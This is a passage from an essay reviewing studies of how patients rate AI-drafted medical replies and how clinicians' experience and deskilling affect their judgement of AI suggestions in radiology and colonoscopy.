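In the Kenyan trial, patients gave a median satisfaction score of 4 out of 5 whether or not their clinician had the AI tool. But patients never saw the tool, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so their scores don't show whether an AI label would have changed their opinion.

Patients in San Diego had more chance of knowing that a reply was partly AI-written, because replies that physicians started from a draft carried a note by default. It said that part of the message had been generated automatically and that the physician had reviewed and edited it. A fair test of the AI label penalty would send the same reply with and without the note, since the messages that carry it also differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, AI drafts tend to be longer, and some of the San Diego physicians liked their empathetic tone while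 others found them "overly nice".

The quality of a medical reply may matter more to readers than whether it is labelled as AI-written. Guo and colleagues found that evaluators often rated AI replies as equal to or better than clinicians' replies for clarity and information, and evaluators in several studies also praised their empathy. If patients marked down a reply labelled as AI-written by 0.24 standard deviations, as readers do with stories, a reply that was 0.30 standard deviations better than the doctor's would still be rated slightly higher. The real penalty for medical advice could be larger, because wrong advice can do harm, or smaller, because patients may care more about accuracy than about who wrote it. Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis suggests that a better record can also outweigh a preference for human providers.

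If patients judge AI largely by its record, using chatbots could change their ratings in either direction. A patient has reason to trust AI-labelled advice more after a chatbot correctly explains a test result, and less after a false alarm. Comparing patients who use chatbots with those who don't would have the same selection problem as comparing light and heavy users of coding tools. A better study would have the same patients rate matched advice under both labels before and after a period of chatbot use.

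### Years in practice and years with a tool

In both the mammography and aneurysm experiments, radiologists with more professional experience were better at resisting wrong suggestions. This doesn't mean that experience with AI has the same effect. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, but saw the same 50 suggestions as everyone else. They probably did better because they were more skilled at reading mammograms, which gave them stronger grounds for disagreeing.

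The radiologists interviewed in Thailand had been in practice for between 5 and 33 years, but all had used AI for four, because the tools became widespread there only around 2021. Differences between them therefore can't come from how long they had used AI. When one of them said that new graduates are more likely to accept its output without question, she was describing an effect of career stage. The British readers' ten sessions took place over three months, which adds little to anyone's professional experience, so they are better suited than the interviews to showing the effect of exposure to a tool, although they produced no clear answer.

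The two kinds of experience may also work against each other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI had become routine, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared results before and after, so a change in patients or workload could explain the drop. If the doctors did get worse, they lost skill but may have kept the same standards and been just as determined to find every growth.

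Such a loss would still affect how they judge AI. A doctor who catches a tool's mistakes by comparing its output with her own reading will catch fewer as her reading gets worse. After several years, she could know the tool's usual errors well but be less able than before to notice an unusual one.
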